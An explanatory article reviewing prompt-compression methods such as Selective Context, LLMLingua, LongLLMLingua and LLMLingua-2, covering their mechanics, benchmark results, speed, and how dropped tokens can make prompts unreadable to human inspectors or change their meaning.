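# Prompt compression that models can read and humans cannot

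## What prompt compression is, and two ways a prompt can be unreadable

Prompt compression means shortening a language model's prompt while trying to keep the model's behaviour the same. The prompt is everything the model takes in before it answers, which may include instructions, worked examples, retrieved documents and the record of a long conversation. Processing long prompts takes money, time and memory, so researchers have built programs to shorten them. Some delete words, some get a model to rewrite the text in dense shorthand, and others replace the text with lists of numbers that the receiving model can use but no person can read.

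The sender is a person, program or model with something to convey. The compressor is the program or model that shortens the sender's message, and the reader model receives the result and acts on it. The inspector is a person, or a tool that a person uses, trying to learn what the sender told the reader model. This is much easier with the readable source, meaning the ordinary text that the compressor started from, than with only the compressed prompt, but for some methods no readable source ever existed.

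### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of tokens that often occur together, according to a 2026 University of Washington lecture. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. Every token has a number, its place in the vocabulary. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), for example, "thanks for all the" becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

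Each of those numbers identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, which is a list of 12,288 numbers in the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. After this lookup, the model works only with the embeddings, so someone with access to its internals can skip the table and put in a list of 12,288 numbers that matches no row. The model will process that list like any other input.

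The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer contains a mechanism called attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin show why this is needed with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first case and the road in the second, but has the same embedding both times, so the difference in meaning has to come from the other tokens.

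Attention works by computing three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To process token $i$, the model multiplies its query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, scales the scores, and converts them into weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this). It then adds up the values in those proportions:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

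Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Attention is the only component of the model that moves information from one token to another, so later tokens can use the prompt only through its keys and values. These don't change while the model writes its answer, so the model stores and reuses them. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache, or more plainly, stored activations. As long as the model has them, it can continue without the text that produced them. Gist tokens rely on this. They are added tokens whose stored activations carry the content of a whole prompt.

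### Why length is expensive

Each attention computation compares about 500,000 pairs of tokens in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million in a prompt of 10,000, so a prompt ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to length. Longer prompts also take more memory. GPT-3 stores a key and a value for every token in each of its 96 layers. Each key or value is 12,288 numbers wide, which comes to about 2.4 million numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a prompt of 2,000 tokens fills more than nine gigabytes. Many newer designs need much less memory because they share keys and values between parts of a layer, but the amount still grows with every token.

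Shorter prompts also cost less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges by the token. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Providers also offer to store a prompt between requests and charge less for rereading it. Anthropic's standard rate for rereading is 10% of the normal input price, and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 5%. At 5%, rereading 10,000 stored tokens costs as much as sending 500 new ones. A compressor would have to remove 95% of the prompt to match that, while storage keeps the whole prompt intact.

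This weakens the price argument for compressing a fixed prompt that an application sends thousands of times. It weakens the argument much less for text that changes with every request, and a stored prompt still takes up its full length in memory and in the model's input window.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, that some compressors are as large as the reader model. Compressing a prompt then takes about as much computation as reading the original, so compression saves computation only while the reader model writes its answer. The savings may be small if the answer is short.

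### Rate and ratio

There are two ways to report how much a compressor has removed. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, the paper that introduced a well-known method for dropping tokens, define the compression rate as compressed length over original length,

$$\tau = \tilde{L}/L,$$

with both lengths in tokens, and the compression ratio as its inverse, $1/\tau$. A compressor that cuts 1,000 tokens to 200 has a rate of 0.2 and a ratio of 5x.

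Papers don't follow this convention consistently. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) uses "compression ratio" for the share of tokens that remain, so its ratio of 0.3 is 3.3x in the other notation. Even Jiang and colleagues depart from the convention at one point, setting $\tau = 5$. Checking whether the number is above or below one is usually enough to tell which notation is meant.

A more serious problem is that both measures count tokens, and a learned vector is much larger than a text token. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token. Its embeddings have 16,384 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one vector takes 262,144 bits, enough to identify every token in a text more than 15,000 tokens long. If a compressor replaces 500 tokens with one vector, the prompt becomes 500 times shorter in tokens but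 about 30 times larger in bits. This still saves money because the reader model has fewer positions to attend to. The larger capacity of vectors probably helps explain why they can reach compression ratios that text can't. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), a paper on compressing text by linguistic rules, leaves vector methods out of its experiments partly because the ratios are not directly comparable.

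### What a compressor tries to preserve

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and these add up, token by token, to a probability for every possible answer. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the reader model gives answer $y$ to the original prompt $x$. The compressor's task is to find a shorter prompt $\tilde{x}$ that leaves these probabilities close to where they were. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Jiang and colleagues:

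$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, P(y \mid x)\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a question with two possible answers. Given the original prompt, the reader model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Given a compressed prompt, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is

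$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.094 + 0.139 = 0.044.$$

A worse compressed prompt, which leads the model to assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, scores 0.51. Swapping the two distributions would change the first figure to 0.037.

In the first case the most likely answer is still "yes", so a test that only marks the model's most likely answer right or wrong would find no difference between the two prompts. Jiang and colleagues score their maths and reasoning problems in roughly this way. They have the reader model choose the most probable token every time, and they count exact matches with the correct answer. The goal in the formula is therefore stricter than the test. An unchanged score offers little reassurance to someone who worries about rare answers, such as a refusal that should come one time in ten and now comes one time in five.

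The formula also has no term for human readability, so a readable prompt and an unreadable one score the same if they have the same length and effect. A compressor built to this goal can therefore produce unreadable prompts without anyone intending it to.

In practice nobody computes the sum in full, because with 128,000 tokens there are already 16 billion possible answers of two tokens. Compressors estimate it from sampled answers, or they work with a stand-in. One stand-in is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each in light of the tokens before it, then

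$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 have a perplexity of about 7.4. A single token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so it is 2 for each of the first two tokens and 100 for the third. The first two add little information that the model couldn't have predicted, so they are the natural ones to drop.

Perplexity is a rough measure of readability. Ordinary prose generally scores low and broken prose high, but the score depends on the model used, and a well-written paragraph on an obscure subject can score as high as a garbled one on a familiar subject.

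### Text that is hard to follow, and vectors that are not text

The literature divides prompts into hard and soft. A hard prompt consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a person can print it as text. Hard prompts may be difficult to follow, but some are harder than others, and patience or a better reader can reduce the difficulty. A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that match no words. Each vector is the same length as a token embedding, and the series enters the model after the embedding table lookup. An inspector needs the model that reads the prompt, or some other tool, to get any words out of it.

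Paraphrasing keeps a prompt readable. In the preprint of their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) shorten a passage about the planets, and the part about Earth becomes "Earth is the third planet from the Sun, with water and known life." Token dropping deletes tokens and leaves the rest in order, which gives "Earth third closest planet Sun. surface water only known planet suitable life." Both versions of the passage have about half the words of the original, and most people could follow either. Heavier token dropping can make a prompt unreadable. In a maths problem that Jiang and colleagues cut by 17x, a line about buying $120 worth of highlighters becomes "bought boxes x0 offters". Tokens can be pieces of words, so dropping them can leave fragments like these.

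Model-written shorthand, produced by methods such as BabelTele, packs text into symbols, abbreviations and mixed languages. A description of the planets might become "Earth=3rd☉; H2O+life; max=Jupiter", which a person can work out given time. Prompts found by automatic search are still made of real tokens, but the search picks them for their effect on the reader model, so a person may recognise every token and learn nothing from the whole. Soft prompts contain nothing a person could recognise. Gist tokens are even further from text, because they pass on stored activations from every layer of the model.

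Papers on compression tend to call the output of all hard methods readable. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* does this, and *Beyond Position Bias* (2026), which proposes a soft method, describes the output of hard ones as "discrete natural language". Output such as "Bought boxes x0 offters" is discrete but probably not natural language, so an inspector should take "readable" in these papers to mean "printable".

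Readability also depends on the reader. Jiang and colleagues asked two of OpenAI's models to restore compressed prompts to full sentences, and found that GPT-4 could do it but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled. Soft prompts are a more extreme case, because most models can't read them either. *IterCOMP* (2026), a paper on compressing documents for question answering, notes that developers usually optimise soft prompts for one model and must retrain them whenever that model changes. This dependence on a single model is hard to reconcile with a suggestion in the survey by Li and colleagues that soft prompts amount to a new language which models could pass among themselves. The survey also lists the dependence among the open problems. Many commercial models accept only text from outside customers, so a sender who rents one has to use a hard prompt.

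Encryption differs from both kinds of unreadability. It is meant to keep a message secret and doesn't shorten it, and anyone with the key can recover the text exactly. A compressed prompt has no key, and often the exact original can't be recovered. The reader model can act on a compressed prompt directly, but it can't do anything useful with properly encrypted text until someone decrypts it. An inspector with a copy of the reader model can therefore give it the compressed prompt, ask it questions and watch what it does. This doesn't work on encrypted text without the key. A sender can also encrypt a compressed prompt, in which case the inspector has to decrypt it and then work out what it means.

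## Dropping the tokens a model could have predicted

Token dropping began with the idea that a model hardly needs the tokens it could have predicted. Later methods changed how the compressor scores each token and how much it deletes from each part of a prompt.

### Selective Context

Yucheng Li (2023), in *Unlocking Context Constraints of LLMs*, proposed an early method called Selective Context. A small language model reads the text and gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The compressor converts that probability into self-information, measured in bits:

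$$I(x_t) = -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit of self-information, and a token with probability 0.01 carries about 6.6 bits. Self-information is the logarithm of the token's perplexity, so both measures rank tokens the same way.

Deleting single tokens leaves very disjointed text, so Li groups tokens into noun phrases and adds up the bits in each phrase. The compressor keeps every phrase at or above a chosen percentile. In Li's example, a paragraph from a machine learning paper, deleting the half of the phrases below the 50th percentile leaves 57.2% of the tokens. More than half the tokens probably remain because adding up bits favours long phrases, so five tokens of one bit each outrank a single token of four bits. Some of the remaining text is easy to follow, such as "built top more than two datasets", but fragments like "design models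 have to how across over" are hard to understand.

A follow-up paper, *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023), found that deleting phrases worked better than deleting single tokens or whole sentences. It also compared Selective Context with random deletion, using ROUGE-1 to measure how many words the reader model's answer to the compressed text shared with its answer to the full text. With half of the text removed, Selective Context scored 0.642 and random deletion 0.576. With 80% removed, Selective Context was only slightly better, at 0.464 against 0.450.

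Li and colleagues score each sentence separately because they noticed that models tend to assign lower self-information to later parts of a text. The drawback is that the compressor scores a fact repeated in three sentences as if it were new each time.

Some text is redundant because the model learned its content in training. Li and colleagues took a passage about efforts to build larger models and deleted the assumption behind those efforts, that more parameters will lead to better performance. When they asked the model what the assumption was, it answered correctly. Someone inspecting the compressed passage would not have found the answer there, because the model supplied it from memory.

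### LLMLingua: a budget for each part of the prompt

Jiang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in Selective Context. It scores each token as if all the earlier ones would stay in the prompt, although many of them will be removed. It also uses a small model to measure how surprising each token is, and that model's probabilities may differ from those of the model that reads the prompt. Their method, LLMLingua, is meant to correct both weaknesses, and it adds a budget controller that sets how much to remove from each part of the prompt.

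The controller divides a prompt into an instruction, a set of demonstrations (worked examples with their answers) and a question. The instruction and question affect the answer directly, so the controller barely touches them. Demonstrations often repeat one another, so they bear most of the cuts. In the experiments, the instruction had a preset rate of 0.85 and the question 0.9, meaning that 85% and 90% of their tokens should remain. The rate for the demonstrations follows from the overall target $\tau$:

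$$\tau_D = \frac{\tau L - \tau_I L_I - \tau_Q L_Q}{L_D}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the whole prompt. The subscripts $I$, $D$ and $Q$ mark the rates and lengths of the instruction, the demonstrations and the question.

A 2,000-token prompt might contain a 100-token instruction, 1,850 tokens of demonstrations and a 50-token question. At a target rate of 0.2, compression can keep up to 400 tokens. The instruction keeps $0.85 \times 100 = 85$ tokens and the question keeps $0.9 \times 50 = 45$. That leaves 270 for the demonstrations, a rate of $270/1850 \approx 0.146$.

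To reach this rate, the controller first selects whole demonstrations rather than deleting tokens evenly. A small language model computes the perplexity of each demonstration, and the controller adds them in order, starting with the highest perplexity, until the next would push the total above $k$ times the demonstration budget. Jiang and colleagues set $k$ to 2, so the limit in the example is 540 tokens. If the first three demonstrations total 525 tokens and a fourth would exceed the limit, the controller keeps those three and discards the rest.

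It then gives the 15 unused tokens to the instruction and question. These total 150 tokens, so each rate rises by 0.1, and the prompt can keep 95 tokens of the instruction and all 50 of the question. To meet the target of 400 tokens, the token-dropping stage must cut the three demonstrations from 525 tokens to 255, a rate of about 0.49.

The published formula for this last stage is confusing because it applies the rate of 0.146 a second time, which would leave only 77 of the 525 tokens, far below the target. *LongLLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, describes the first stage as cutting the prompt to $k$ times the target and the second as cutting it the rest of the way. This matches the arithmetic here.

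In this example the compressor deletes 1,600 tokens, 1,325 of them by removing whole demonstrations. A high compression ratio is therefore a poor measure of how garbled the surviving text is. The prompt containing the highlighter problem that became "bought boxes x0 offters" was compressed 17x overall, but the problem itself shrank from 249 tokens to 144, or about 1.7x. Even so, an inspector would find the problem hard to read, and would find no trace of the demonstrations that the controller removed.

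### Dropping tokens in segments

Once the budget controller has finished, LLMLingua splits what remains into segments of 100 tokens and works through them in order. For each token in a segment, the small model computes

$$p(s_{j,i} \mid s_{j,<i}, \tilde{s}_{<j})$$

where $s_{j,i}$ is token $i$ of segment $j$, $s_{j,<i}$ stands for the tokens before it in the same segment, and $\tilde{s}_{<j}$ stands for the earlier segments in their compressed form. The compressor sets a threshold for the segment according to its rate, keeps the tokens whose perplexity exceeds the threshold, and adds them to the compressed text. Then it moves on to the next segment.

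Compressing the prompt in segments helps preserve names and other rare words, which are hard to predict at first mention and easier afterwards. If the compressor scored the whole prompt in one pass, it would treat later mentions of a name as predictable even if it cut parts of the first one. When it works in segments, the small model scores each segment using only what remains of the earlier ones, so a later mention becomes harder to predict and is more likely to be kept. Within a segment, the small model still scores each token as if all the tokens before it in that segment were kept.

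To make the small model behave more like the reader model, Jiang and colleagues trained it on the reader model's answers to a set of instructions. They call this alignment. It requires only the reader model's text output, so it works with commercial models whose internals customers cannot access.

### What LLMLingua achieved in 2023

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the main reader model. Newer models have long replaced it, so the scores are dated, but the comparisons between prompts are still useful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks.

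| Prompt | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K correct | BIG-Bench Hard tokens | BIG-Bench Hard correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 2,366 | 78.85 | 774 | 70.07 |
| One demonstration, uncut | 422 | 77.10 | 284 | 69.60 |
| LLMLingua, lightest setting | 446 (5x) | 79.08 | 288 (3x) | 70.11 |
| LLMLingua, heaviest setting | 117 (20x) | 77.33 | 110 (7x) | 56.85 |
| Selective Context, heaviest setting | 157 (15x) | 44.20 | 108 (7x) | 47.37 |
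| No demonstrations | 11 | 48.75 | 16 | 32.32 |

At 5x compression, the GSM8K prompt scores 0.23 points higher than the original. That is a difference of three problems out of about 1,300, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference is too small for this test to distinguish from chance.

The second row of the table shows that a single uncut demonstration scored within two points of LLMLingua at 5x and used slightly fewer tokens, so most of the long prompt was unnecessary to begin with. The case for LLMLingua is stronger at 20x, where 117 tokens of damaged text scored 77.33, compared with 66.67 for choosing whole sentences, which used 195 tokens. Selective Context did worse on GSM8K than a prompt with no demonstrations, perhaps because it deleted reasoning steps and left the model with misleading examples.

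Compression lowered scores more on BIG-Bench Hard, from 70.07 to 61.60 at 5x and to 56.85 at 7x. Most of the loss came on hard reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of seven objects that people swap among themselves. GSM8K scores also dropped sharply once compression reached around 25x to 30x.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on GSM8K at 5x. Choosing demonstrations at random instead of by perplexity lowered the score the most, by 6.3 points. Scoring all the tokens in a single pass lowered it by 6.2 points, removing the budget controller by 5.5, and using the same rate for every part of the prompt by 1.8. Removing alignment lowered it by only 0.46 points, or about six problems, which is too few to show that alignment helps. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter compressor with GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, lowered scores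 by only one to two points.

The choice of demonstrations and the segment-by-segment scoring therefore accounted for most of LLMLingua's performance, and the small model's resemblance to the reader model mattered less than the original criticism of Selective Context suggested. Readability was not a goal, and in a Microsoft blog post Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed prompts "may be difficult for humans to understand". They also report that LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for answering questions from documents, already included LLMLingua.

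### Using the question to choose

LLMLingua scores the rest of the prompt without using the question. This is a problem when only one of twenty documents in the prompt contains the answer, because an irrelevant document can be full of surprising words. LongLLMLingua, an extension for long prompts, uses the question twice.

The compressor built by Jiang and colleagues first ranks the documents by how probable the model finds the question after reading each one. The reverse measure, how probable each document is given the question, produces similar scores for all of them because most of a document has nothing to do with the question. They also add a sentence after the question stating that the documents contain the answer, which strengthens the link between question and document. The compressor keeps the documents that make the question and this sentence most probable, and puts the best ones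 first because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

It then scores the tokens inside those documents by what the authors call contrastive perplexity:

$$s_i = \mathrm{PPL}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mathrm{PPL}(x_i \mid x^{\text{que}}, x_{<i})$$

The first term is the token's perplexity given the preceding text, and the second is its perplexity given both that text and the question. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.01 without the question, and therefore a perplexity of 100. Adding the question raises the first token's probability to 0.1, which lowers its perplexity to 10, and leaves the second token's unchanged. The first token then scores 90 and the second scores zero, whereas under ordinary perplexity both would score 100.

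On NaturalQuestions, a set of questions with accompanying documents, LongLLMLingua raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by up to 21.4% with about a quarter of the tokens. The largest gain came when the relevant document was tenth in the original prompt. With the document in that position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower on prompts compressed by Selective Context and LLMLingua, which don't use the question, than on a prompt with no documents. But a compressor that uses the question must process the same documents again for every new question.

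Compression can also garble names, which reader models tend to copy from the prompt into their answers. In one example, compression shortens "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to "Wilhelmgen", and the model answers "Wilhelmgen". LongLLMLingua repairs such answers by finding the matching passage in the original prompt and substituting the full name, which works only if the original prompt has been kept.

### LLMLingua-2: learning what to keep

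A token can be hard to predict but of little use to the reader model. Perplexity also doesn't depend on anything that comes after the token. In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced perplexity with a model trained on examples of good compression.

They got the examples by asking GPT-4 to shorten transcripts of public meetings. They told it to remove unimportant words, and not to reorder, change, abbreviate or add any. They asked for the shortest text from which GPT-4 itself could rebuild the original, and set no target length because GPT-4 often ignored such targets. They also split each transcript into chunks of at most 512 tokens, because GPT-4 cut far too much from long texts. In one test on other documents, it compressed whole texts by 21x, and the score on questions about them was 27.9. With chunks, it compressed the text by 2.6x and the score was 36.7.

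Pan and colleagues then turned GPT-4's shortened texts into labels. For each word in a shortened text, a program looked for the same word near the expected position in the original and marked it "keep". It marked every other word in the original "discard". GPT-4 sometimes broke its instructions by changing a verb's tense or moving a word, so the researchers allowed for small differences in form, then threw out the 5% of examples with the most new words and the 10% with the worst matching. The shortened transcripts averaged 1,415 tokens, down from 3,635.

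They then trained an encoder on the labels. An encoder is a model that reads a whole passage at once, so it can judge each word using the text after it as well as before. Theirs has 355 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the small model that LLMLingua used. For each word, it computes the probability that the label is "keep". To cut a 1,000-word text to 200 words, the compressor keeps the 200 with the highest probabilities, in their original order.

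This is why the method doesn't need perplexity. LLMLingua had no examples of which tokens mattered, so it used predictability as a substitute. The encoder was trained on thousands of examples and estimates directly whether a word is worth keeping. But it imitates GPT-4's judgments of which words are unimportant rather than measuring the effect on the reader model, so it also relies on a substitute, though probably a better one.

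LLMLingua-2 also averages the probabilities of the tokens in each word and keeps or drops the whole word. The result is easier to read than LLMLingua's, as an example from Pan and colleagues shows. The original text lists nine objects, asks how many are fruits, and gets the answer by adding six ones.

| Version | How the list begins | The sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 139 tokens | "a blackberry, a clarinet, a nectarine, a plum, a strawberry, a banana, a flute" | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
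| LLMLingua, 57 tokens | "a blackberry, a a ne a a a a, many have" | 1 + 1 = 6 |
| LLMLingua-2, 54 tokens | "clarinet, nectarine, strawberry, violin. How many fruits" | 1 + 1 = 6 |

LLMLingua kept seven copies of "a" and deleted nearly all the nouns. A reader of the LLMLingua-2 version could at least tell that the task is to count fruits. Both methods deleted four of the six ones in the sum, which made it false, so a reader can't assume that a statement in the compressed text was in the original.

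On questions about meeting transcripts, the kind of text it was trained on, LLMLingua-2 scored 86.92 at 3.1x compression, close to the full text's 87.75. LLMLingua scored 67.52 at 2.5x. Texts shortened by GPT-4, which LLMLingua-2 was trained to imitate, scored slightly lower than LLMLingua-2's, at 84.86. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on many examples evened out GPT-4's individual mistakes.

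LLMLingua-2's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar material. LongBench is a collection of tasks with long inputs, which averaged about 10,300 tokens in this test. With the inputs cut to about 2,000 tokens, LLMLingua-2 scored 39.1, LLMLingua 34.6 and Selective Context 24.8, compared with 44.0 for the full inputs. LongLLMLingua scored highest, at 48.0, so using the question to decide what to keep helped more than better estimates of which words matter in general. On GSM8K at 5x compression, LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 both scored 79.08.

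In *Selection-p*, Chung, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested compressors at 10x compression on nine classification tasks, with demonstrations totalling about 750 tokens. LLMLingua scored 62.2 on average and LLMLingua-2 scored 62.3. Keeping a tenth of the demonstrations whole and deleting the rest also scored 62.3. This suggests that the token dropping in both methods was no better than using fewer examples. The result doesn't apply to the full LLMLingua method, because the researchers switched off its budget controller to compare token dropping alone.

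The paper's own compressor, Selection-p, scored 67.4, compared with 68.2 for the full set of demonstrations. It also learns to keep or drop each token, but without labels from GPT-4. During training, a language model must predict the next token from the tokens that were kept, and the compressor learns from the model's errors. This training objective is closer to the real goal of compression than perplexity or GPT-4's labels are.

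### How much time compression saves

Compression takes time too, so it helps only if it saves the reader model more time than the compressor uses. Jiang and colleagues estimated the total computation for a 5x cut in prompt length with a compressor 25 times smaller than the reader model. The compressor processes the equivalent of 1.6 prompts because it scores some tokens more than once. It uses a twenty-fifth of the reader model's computation per token, so it adds 0.064 to the 0.2 of the prompt that the reader model still has to process. The total is 0.264 of the original computation, a reduction of nearly 4x. If the two models were the same size, the total would be $1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8$, and compression would nearly double the work of reading the prompt.

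The early papers reported large speedups. With LLMLingua, compressing a prompt and answering it took 1.7 to 5.7 times less time than answering the full prompt. Pan and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 to 2.9 times for LLMLingua-2. In their test, Selective Context took more than 15 seconds to compress a prompt, longer than the 14.9 seconds the reader model needed to answer it uncompressed.

The most thorough later test is less encouraging. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 30,000 trials with the LLMLingua family, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, two commercial models and three kinds of hardware. It focused on the time until the reader model produces its first token, where a shorter prompt should help most.

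The results depended heavily on the software that ran the reader model. With Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, compression made a 7-billion-parameter model start its answer three to four times sooner when the prompt was longer than 2,000 tokens and the ratio was at least 5x. With vLLM, which is designed to run models efficiently, compression made the same model slower for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens at ratios of up to 5x. The 70-billion-parameter model on vLLM sped up by at most 1.4x, and only with prompts of 16,000 tokens.

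Compression did not reliably speed up the two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. With long prompts, it sometimes more than doubled the wait. Kummer and colleagues think that providers already process prompts so efficiently that an outside compressor can't save as much time as it takes to run. Both models are now old, and the tests sent one request at a time, so results might differ on a busy server. Even if compression saves no time, it can still lower the bill where the provider charges by the token.

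*PoC* (2026), a paper about predicting how much compression a text can take, gives a more favourable picture. Its compressor needs about 27.5 milliseconds for each chunk of 512 tokens, while the reader model takes 5,283 milliseconds without compression. The two papers report similar compressor speeds. At *PoC*'s rate, 48,000 tokens would take about 2.6 seconds, and Kummer and colleagues measured just under 3 seconds for LLMLingua-2 at the same length. *PoC*'s results look better because its reader model is slower, which makes the time spent on compression small by comparison.

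LLMLingua is much slower than its successor, LLMLingua-2. It took up to 21 seconds to compress a prompt of 48,000 tokens, and 13 of those seconds went to steps other than running the small model. It also needed 12.5 to 16.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 2 to 3.25 for LLMLingua-2.

### Whether the compressor delivers the requested length

LLMLingua often misses its target compression rate. Kummer and colleagues found an average error of less than 0.05 for prompts of 100 tokens, but more than 0.15 for prompts longer than 8,000. With an error of 0.15, a user who asks for half of a 10,000-token prompt could get 6,500 tokens or 3,500. Chung and colleagues had also noticed a large gap between the requested and actual rates.

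One cause is that the prompt is divided into segments, and the last segment stays uncompressed if the prompt's length isn't a multiple of the segment size. Kummer and colleagues blame this for a large error at 500 tokens. The 2023 paper used segments of 100 tokens, which divide 500 evenly, so they were presumably using a different size, perhaps the 200 of LongLLMLingua. LLMLingua-2 ranks all the words and keeps a fixed number, so it stayed close to the target at every length they tested.

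A compressor can reach its target length and still delete words the task needs. Kummer and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to cut LongBench prompts to 3,000 tokens, an average ratio of about 3.7x. The effect varied widely by task. Summary quality held up even at 5.7x. On two tasks with worked examples, the compressed prompts did nearly as well as the originals, but so did prompts with no examples, so the examples had added little in the first place. On two classification tasks, scores fell by up to 52%, probably because the compressor removed the words that showed each example's class. Accuracy also fell sharply, sometimes to below 50%, when the model had to identify which numbered paragraph matched a description, because the compressor had deleted the paragraph numbers.

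## What is lost when tokens are dropped

An instruction's meaning can depend on a token that is easy to predict. For example, a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) might contain three rules: "Do not share customer addresses. Do not refund more than $1500. Do not delete an account without approval." Because the first two rules begin with "Do not", the third "not" is easy to predict. If a language model gives it a probability of 0.95, its perplexity is about 1.05, barely above the minimum of 1. A compressor that deletes predictable tokens will probably remove it, along with "Do" and "an", leaving "delete account without approval". Many models also split numbers into single digits or short groups of digits, so deleting one token can turn $1500 into $150.

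The compressor can also keep tokens that don't matter, which is less harmful but wastes space. If the same prompt ended with a reference number such as "QX-7741-B", the compressor would keep it because no model could predict it, even though it is irrelevant to the rules.

Ordinary file compression also relies on predictability, but it stores enough information to restore the text exactly. If "not" has a predicted probability of 0.95, the compressor can store it in about 0.07 bits and any other token in 4.3 bits or more. Token dropping stores nothing for a deleted token and doesn't mark where it was, so a reader model that receives "delete account" cannot determine whether the sender wrote "not" before it.

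### Fragments of words and numbers

Mao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Parse Trees Guided LLM Prompt Compression*, compressed a BBC News passage about a brewery with several methods. LLMLingua reduced "1988" to "8", "duo" to "o" and "selling" to "elling". A person could guess "selling" but not the year. Selective Context left more words whole, but some, such as "now" and "over" from "they now have over a dozen beers", carry little information. This is one passage, chosen by researchers presenting a competing method, so we can't tell from it how common such damage is.

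Dropping part of a word is sometimes harmless. *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a compressor that learned to shorten "Identify the odd one" to "Ident odd one", which is still easy to follow. Readers can usually complete a familiar word from its beginning, but they can't work out the missing digits of a number.

PartPrompt, a competing method, uses grammar as well as probability. It arranges each sentence as a tree in which every word hangs from the word it depends on, then prunes the least valuable branches. Mao and colleagues cut news articles to half their length and used BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, to compare the reader model's output for the shortened articles with its output for the full ones. With Mixtral 8x7B as the reader model, PartPrompt scored 74.6, LLMLingua-2 71.4, and LLMLingua and Selective Context 69.5 each. PartPrompt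 can still lose negation, because "not" hangs from the verb it negates and can be pruned while the verb stays.

The harm from deleting tokens also depends on the model that reads the compressed text. Articles halved by Selective Context scored 69.0 with Qwen2-72B but 6.2 with Llama 3 70B, which often returned an empty response. PartPrompt's versions of the articles scored 70.9 with Llama 3. On Chinese newspaper text, Selective Context and LLMLingua-2 produced a lot of unreadable output, perhaps because a Chinese character can take several tokens and losing one of them destroys the character.

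### Code and mathematics

*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) compared programming problems with step-by-step reasoning problems of similar length. With half the tokens kept, scores relative to the uncompressed prompts were 0.95 for code and 0.88 for reasoning. With 30% kept, they fell to 0.70 for code and 0.10 for reasoning.

Johnson's explanation is that selecting tokens by perplexity happens to keep the ones that matter in code and drop the ones that matter in mathematics. Python keywords such as "def" are unusual in ordinary prose, so a language model gives them a low probability and the compressor keeps them. In "The farmer has 15 apples", the model gives a number after "has" a high probability, so the compressor deletes "15" even though the answer depends on it.

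The evidence for this explanation is weak. Johnson analysed 723 tokens and found a mean perplexity of 928,636 for Python keywords, 11,697 for content words and 9,195 for numbers. But the standard deviation was 108,283 for the 105 content words and 58,973 for the 54 numbers. The difference between the means for content words and numbers is only about a fifth of its standard error, so the data don't show that numbers are easier to predict.

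The farmer example is also doubtful. A model may predict that a number comes next, but it can't predict which one. If it considers fifty numbers equally likely, "15" has a perplexity of 50, and a compressor might well keep it. Numbers are easier to predict when they repeat, as in the sum of six ones, where LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 each deleted four of the ones.

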